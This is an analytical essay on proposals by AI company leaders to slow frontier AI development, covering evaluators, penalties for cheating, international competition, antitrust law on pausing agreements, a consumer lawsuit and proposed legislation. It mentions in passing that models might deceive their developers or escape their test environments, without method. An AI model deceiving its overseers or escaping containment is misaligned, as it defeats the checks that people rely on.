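The differences became clearer on 30 November. Amodei published a second essay proposing legislation, and a few hours later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans an AI system could become (UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026)). OpenAI's proposal would limit how capable AI may become but not how fast it improves, so a company could comply while racing towards the limit.

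### Who would have to slow down

The three steps apply to "frontier AI companies", but the proposal doesn't name them or set a capability threshold, so it is unclear whether Meta, Nvidia or Mistral would have to take part. On the podcast transcribed in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that nobody can measure the frontier. The Frontier Model Forum's definition would be a poor substitute, because most members would stop qualifying during a long slowdown.

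Checkpoints avoid part of this problem because any developer whose model reached the dangerous ability would have to pass the tests, even if nobody had invited it to join. But somebody still has to choose the ability and the tests. If the four companies that first supported the plan chose them, they could set a threshold that suited their own models. A public agency or an independent panel would be a better choice to write the rule, and evaluators such as METR could verify compliance without setting the rule themselves.

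For a new entrant, the type of limit matters as much as the right to join. Suppose the leader trains its models with 100 units of computing power and a newcomer uses 20. If a rule lets both grow by the same 50% a year, after three years the leader has about 338 units and the newcomer about 68. The gap has grown from 80 units to 270, and the newcomer cannot close it under the rule. A ceiling of 150 units for everyone would stop the leader within a year and let the newcomer catch up. The leading companies therefore have a commercial reason to prefer the percentage rule, even if they sincerely want to slow down.

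Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, similarly argued that even if Amodei's concern is genuine, Anthropic is currently winning the race whose speed he wants to help set. Karpf questioned whether the industry should regulate itself at all.

The cost of evaluators could also keep newcomers out. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* reported that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. A start-up with one model would presumably need far less evaluation, but most start-ups could not meet a rule that required the same arrangement from everyone. Critics of the nuclear operators' institute ask whether inspectors who depend on an industry's money will be strict with it, and the payment to Accenture raises the same question.

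### What happens to a company that speeds up

Evaluators could discover that a company had broken the agreement, but the three steps include no penalty for breaking it. The other companies' obvious response would be to speed up too.

To see when that threat would work, suppose two companies each earn 3 a month if both go slowly and 1 if both race. If only one races, it earns 4 and the other earns nothing. In any single month, racing earns a company more whatever the other does, which is why Axios calls this a prisoner's dilemma. But if the slow company starts racing as soon as it discovers the cheating, the cheat earns 4 a month until then and 1 a month afterwards.

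If evaluators discover the cheating after one month, the cheating company gets 15 over a year, compared with 36 if it had been honest. If they take a year to discover it, the company gets 48 in that year instead of 36, then loses that advantage over the next six months, when it gets 1 a month instead of 3. In that case, a company that expected the race to end within 18 months would cheat. In general, a company gets more by cheating if the cheating goes undiscovered for more than two-thirds of the remaining race.

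This explains why Amodei put evaluators first and shows what could go wrong if their access is poor. The blogger thezvi wrote in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the labs had promised evaluators full employee-like access but had not given it, partly to protect intellectual property.

The example optimistically assumes that a cheat's advantage disappears once the other company responds. If AI is helping to build better AI, a few months' head start could grow instead, and the other company would be too late in carrying out its threat to race. Doing so would also bring back the race the agreement was supposed to prevent. A fine would be a better punishment because the honest companies could keep developing AI slowly after the cheat had paid it.

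### Developers that stay outside

American companies could lose the benefit of slowing down if developers elsewhere caught up. How much time they would gain depends on their lead. Suppose Chinese developers would need nine months to reach the Americans' current level. If the Americans halve their speed and the Chinese don't change theirs, the lead disappears after 18 months. In that time the Americans do nine months' work at their old pace, so they gain nine months for safety research.

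However sharply the leaders slow down, the time they gain before anyone overtakes them equals their lead. Even if the Americans stop completely, they gain only the nine months the Chinese need to catch up. Gaining the extra year or two that Amodei wants requires a lead of that length or an agreement with China.

Amodei asked the United States both to slow down and to widen its lead through controls on chip exports. The New Indian Express thought this contradictory, but the two requests are compatible because a longer lead would allow a longer slowdown. The more practical difficulty is that China may see the export controls as the proposal's real purpose. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI through technological barriers.

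*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. Lifland would pause research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international agreement. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, and worries about authoritarian states building advanced AI first. They disagree mainly about how long safety research needs. A domestic agreement could achieve a lot if a year is enough, but if the research takes ten years, such an agreement is useful mostly as a first step towards an international one.

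An international limit on the pace of AI development would be hard to verify, because a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. The New Indian Express pointed out that the 1963 nuclear test ban treaty left out underground tests because other countries could not detect them from a distance.

Once an open-weight developer publishes a model, the companies in the agreement cannot recall it, and anyone can continue training it. But followers learn partly from the leaders' published research and partly by copying their models' answers. When the leaders slow down, the followers have less to learn from, so the slowdown might last longer than the simple arithmetic suggests.

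### Why the law treats a slowdown differently

Companies that exchange warnings about jailbreaks still compete to build the best model, but an agreement to slow down reduces competition over what their customers pay for. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explained that a court could treat such an agreement as an output restriction, which is an agreement among competitors to limit the production, development or availability of a product.

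Courts ordinarily condemn agreements to restrict output per se, without hearing the companies' reasons. They sometimes make an exception when they have little experience with a type of agreement, or when the product could not exist without an agreement. Football teams, for instance, must agree on rules before they can play each other. AI companies can build models without agreeing on anything, so they would have to rely on the first exception and argue that nothing like a safety pause has come before the courts.

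Even if a court agreed to weigh the reasons, it might not accept safety as one of them. In *National Soc. of Professional Engineers v. U.S.* (1978), the Supreme Court considered an ethical rule that stopped engineers from competing on price. Engineers could not quote a price until a client had chosen one of them, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*. The society argued that competitive bidding would lead to worse engineering and endanger the public. The Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

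The Court reasoned that Congress had already chosen competition, so competitors could not defend a restriction by arguing that competition was harmful. It therefore didn't need to decide whether cheap engineering was dangerous. The argument for slowing AI is uncomfortably similar, since Amodei blames commercial incentives for a "race to the bottom".

Unlike the engineers' rule, which covered simple projects as well as dangerous ones, a pause could begin only after a model had failed a specific test. An engineer's client can also ask about quality before hiring. Felstead notes that an AI catastrophe, by contrast, would mostly hurt people who had never bought anything from the developer, and thinks a court might therefore be more lenient. But for a company to find out, its lawyers would have to advise it to risk years of litigation and triple damages.

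### Four kinds of pause

*Coordinated pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, proposes a detailed scheme for pausing. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous abilities. When a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it and pauses work on similar models. Other developers receive a warning and pause similar work. Nobody publishes related research during the pause. Researchers study the danger and add safeguards, and work resumes once the models meet set safety thresholds.

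The scheme has four versions, and Felstead assessed the legal risk of each. This table starts with the least risky:

| Version | Who commits to what | Risk under American antitrust law |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing requirement | A law or regulation orders developers to pause | None, because they are obeying the law |
| Voluntary pausing | Each developer decides alone, under public pressure | Little, because there is no agreement |
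| Mutual auditor | Each developer contracts separately with the same auditor, and pauses when the auditor reports a failure at its own company or another | Substantial, but easier to defend if the auditor is independent and the tests leave it no discretion |
| Pausing agreement | Developers contract with one another to arrange tests, report failures and pause | Considerable, with a real chance of per se treatment |

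The mutual auditor may not avoid the problem, even though no developer signs anything with a competitor. A court could easily see the separate contracts as a single arrangement, because a failed test of OpenAI's model could force Google to stop work and so reduce its output.

Voluntary pausing is the safest version companies can adopt themselves, but also the weakest. Felstead points to the 2023 open letter that asked all AI labs to pause for six months. It collected tens of thousands of signatures, but no lab paused.

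Felstead's most important point is that the features that would make a pause work are also evidence of an agreement. If six companies each announced that they would be careful, nobody could prove that they had agreed on anything or that one of them had broken its word. If they instead signed a limit on training, let an auditor check it every month, and agreed to pay $500 million if they exceeded it, the agreement might hold. But the contract would also make a plaintiff's case much easier to prove, because it would state who agreed, what they agreed to limit, and how they would punish a company that produced too much, all of which a cartel needs to fix output.

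A commitment can also start as one company's decision and become an agreement between companies. OpenAI's charter promises that if a careful project comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. OpenAI could decide to stop on its own, but assistance requires the other company's consent, and Felstead thinks an arrangement to provide it could become an agreement to restrict output.

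### A lawsuit from public statements

Six days after Amodei's essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They pay for AI subscriptions and argue that a slowdown would make those subscriptions less valuable, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. They want triple damages for a nationwide class of subscribers and a court order ending the alleged agreement.

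The complaint, which contains no leaked emails, relies on the executives' own words, as Stan (2026) described in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. It treats Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. Two days after the essay, Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an antitrust exemption. The next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

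The plaintiffs also argue that Amodei's request for a waiver shows the companies knew they were coordinating, and that going ahead without one shows intent. If courts accepted this reasoning, careful companies would learn not to ask in public whether a safety plan was legal.

The public endorsements alone seem weak evidence of a deal. By saying "Dario is right," Musk did not commit to training anything more slowly, and a company can admit evaluators without limiting its output. Lehane's statement is more useful to the plaintiffs because it describes joint work. Much will depend on whether the companies discussed safety methods in those weeks or how quickly each would release its next model. There is no public record of a ruling on these claims.

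### The argument over a waiver

Amodei wanted the government to mediate the companies' discussions or "at least enable" them by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to CBS News. If the waiver covered only conversations and not limits on development, companies could lawfully negotiate a slowdown, but carrying it out could still break the law.

Lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies asked whether the requested antitrust exemption would strengthen the largest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson spoke of "moat-digging", meaning that established companies were building barriers against new competitors. The Justice Department was more accommodating and offered meetings and possible guidance. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern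 the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, dismissed the call for an exemption as "a ruse".

Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter, the Biden administration's chief antitrust enforcers, thought companies needed no antitrust exemption. They are right about much of Amodei's plan, because a company can admit evaluators, publish its safety research or delay its own model without asking its rivals. Their view is less convincing for a binding limit on development, the part of the plan a company cannot carry out alone and the form of cooperation Felstead regards as riskiest.

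Il Foglio argued that the plan would raise rivals' costs, because Anthropic would accept a burden voluntarily and then ask the state to impose it on everyone else. Smaller firms have good reason to worry about this, but their fears have more to do with the terms of a waiver than with whether one should exist. A waiver could require open admission on published criteria, the presence of a government official at the talks, and a ban on participants discussing prices or customers. It could also expire after a year unless Congress renewed it. Felstead opposes a general exemption but supports a narrow mechanism with conditions like these.

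A waiver from the Justice Department or the FTC would only be a promise that the agency itself won't sue. Consumers and state attorneys general could still sue unless Congress barred them from doing so. Even an act of Congress would not protect the companies in Europe, where they also sell their models and the European Commission enforces its own competition law.

### What existing law already allows

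A business review letter is the Justice Department's advance opinion on a joint project. It is useful for a plan with clear limits, such as an exchange of test results, and publishing it would let smaller firms see what the large ones were doing. But the department can change its mind, and the letter doesn't bind the FTC, the states or private plaintiffs. The consumers in California could have sued even if the companies had received a letter.

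The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives more protection. Courts must judge joint research under the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government of their venture pay only actual damages instead of triple damages if they lose an antitrust suit. Developers could use the act to jointly study how to detect deception in their models.

Holland & Knight warn that the act gives only partial protection. It generally doesn't cover an agreement that restricts what members may research outside the venture, unless the restriction is needed to protect confidential information. A promise not to train a larger model is such a restriction. The act also protects organisations that develop standards, but the lower damages don't apply to the companies that take part in them. A safety body could therefore write a checkpoint with some legal protection, but its members would have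 much less if they agreed to stop work whenever a model failed the checkpoint.

In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said in a joint statement on cybersecurity that properly designed exchanges of technical information about threats, such as malware signatures, are unlikely to violate antitrust law. The Frontier Model Forum's exchange of jailbreaks fits this description fairly well. A warning that a model has escaped from its test environment might also fit, if it describes how the escape happened. The statement offers no such assurance to companies that share their training schedules, which are business plans, or agree to change them. It is also only a statement of policy, so it does not prevent private plaintiffs from suing.

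None of these routes covers a binding agreement to slow down. Several respondents to the Justice Department and FTC's inquiry into new collaboration guidelines asked for protection for safety work. Senators also tried to address the issue by amending the annual defence bill. By early December, neither effort had publicly produced new guidelines or a waiver.

### From an agreement to a law

By then Amodei was asking for federal legislation instead. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five elements for it, and UA.News quoted him as saying that only a law could make every company comply. Companies would have to assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally. Outsiders would test models, and the government could block dangerous ones. Evaluators would work inside each company, and companies would have to meet safety thresholds before making their models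 more capable.

The remaining element is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* describes it as a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to develop its successor. The rule would slow companies most when AI was speeding up their research most. A 90-day wait would lengthen a six-month development cycle to nine months, but if AI had cut the cycle to two months, the same wait would more than double it, to five.

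Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Smaller research projects continued, which would make up some of the lost time. Because Anthropic made this decision alone, the delay resembles voluntary pausing and carries little antitrust risk. Competitors can still use the delay to catch up.

A law would settle most of the membership questions that the September plan left open. Congress would decide which developers the law covers, new entrants would not need their rivals' approval, and companies that broke the rules would answer to a public authority. Felstead calls legislation the cleanest solution, since companies that obey a legal duty are not conspiring. Competition law also generally protects joint lobbying, so companies could lawfully ask Congress together to impose a 90-day wait, even though they would risk triple damages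 by agreeing on one themselves.

Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further, with a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. Amodei's version would permit such systems if their developers met the safety requirements, so much would depend on who wrote the thresholds. He also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and opposes letting compliance protect companies from lawsuits. Ball's plan for private certifiers, by contrast, would have offered developers that protection in return for joining.
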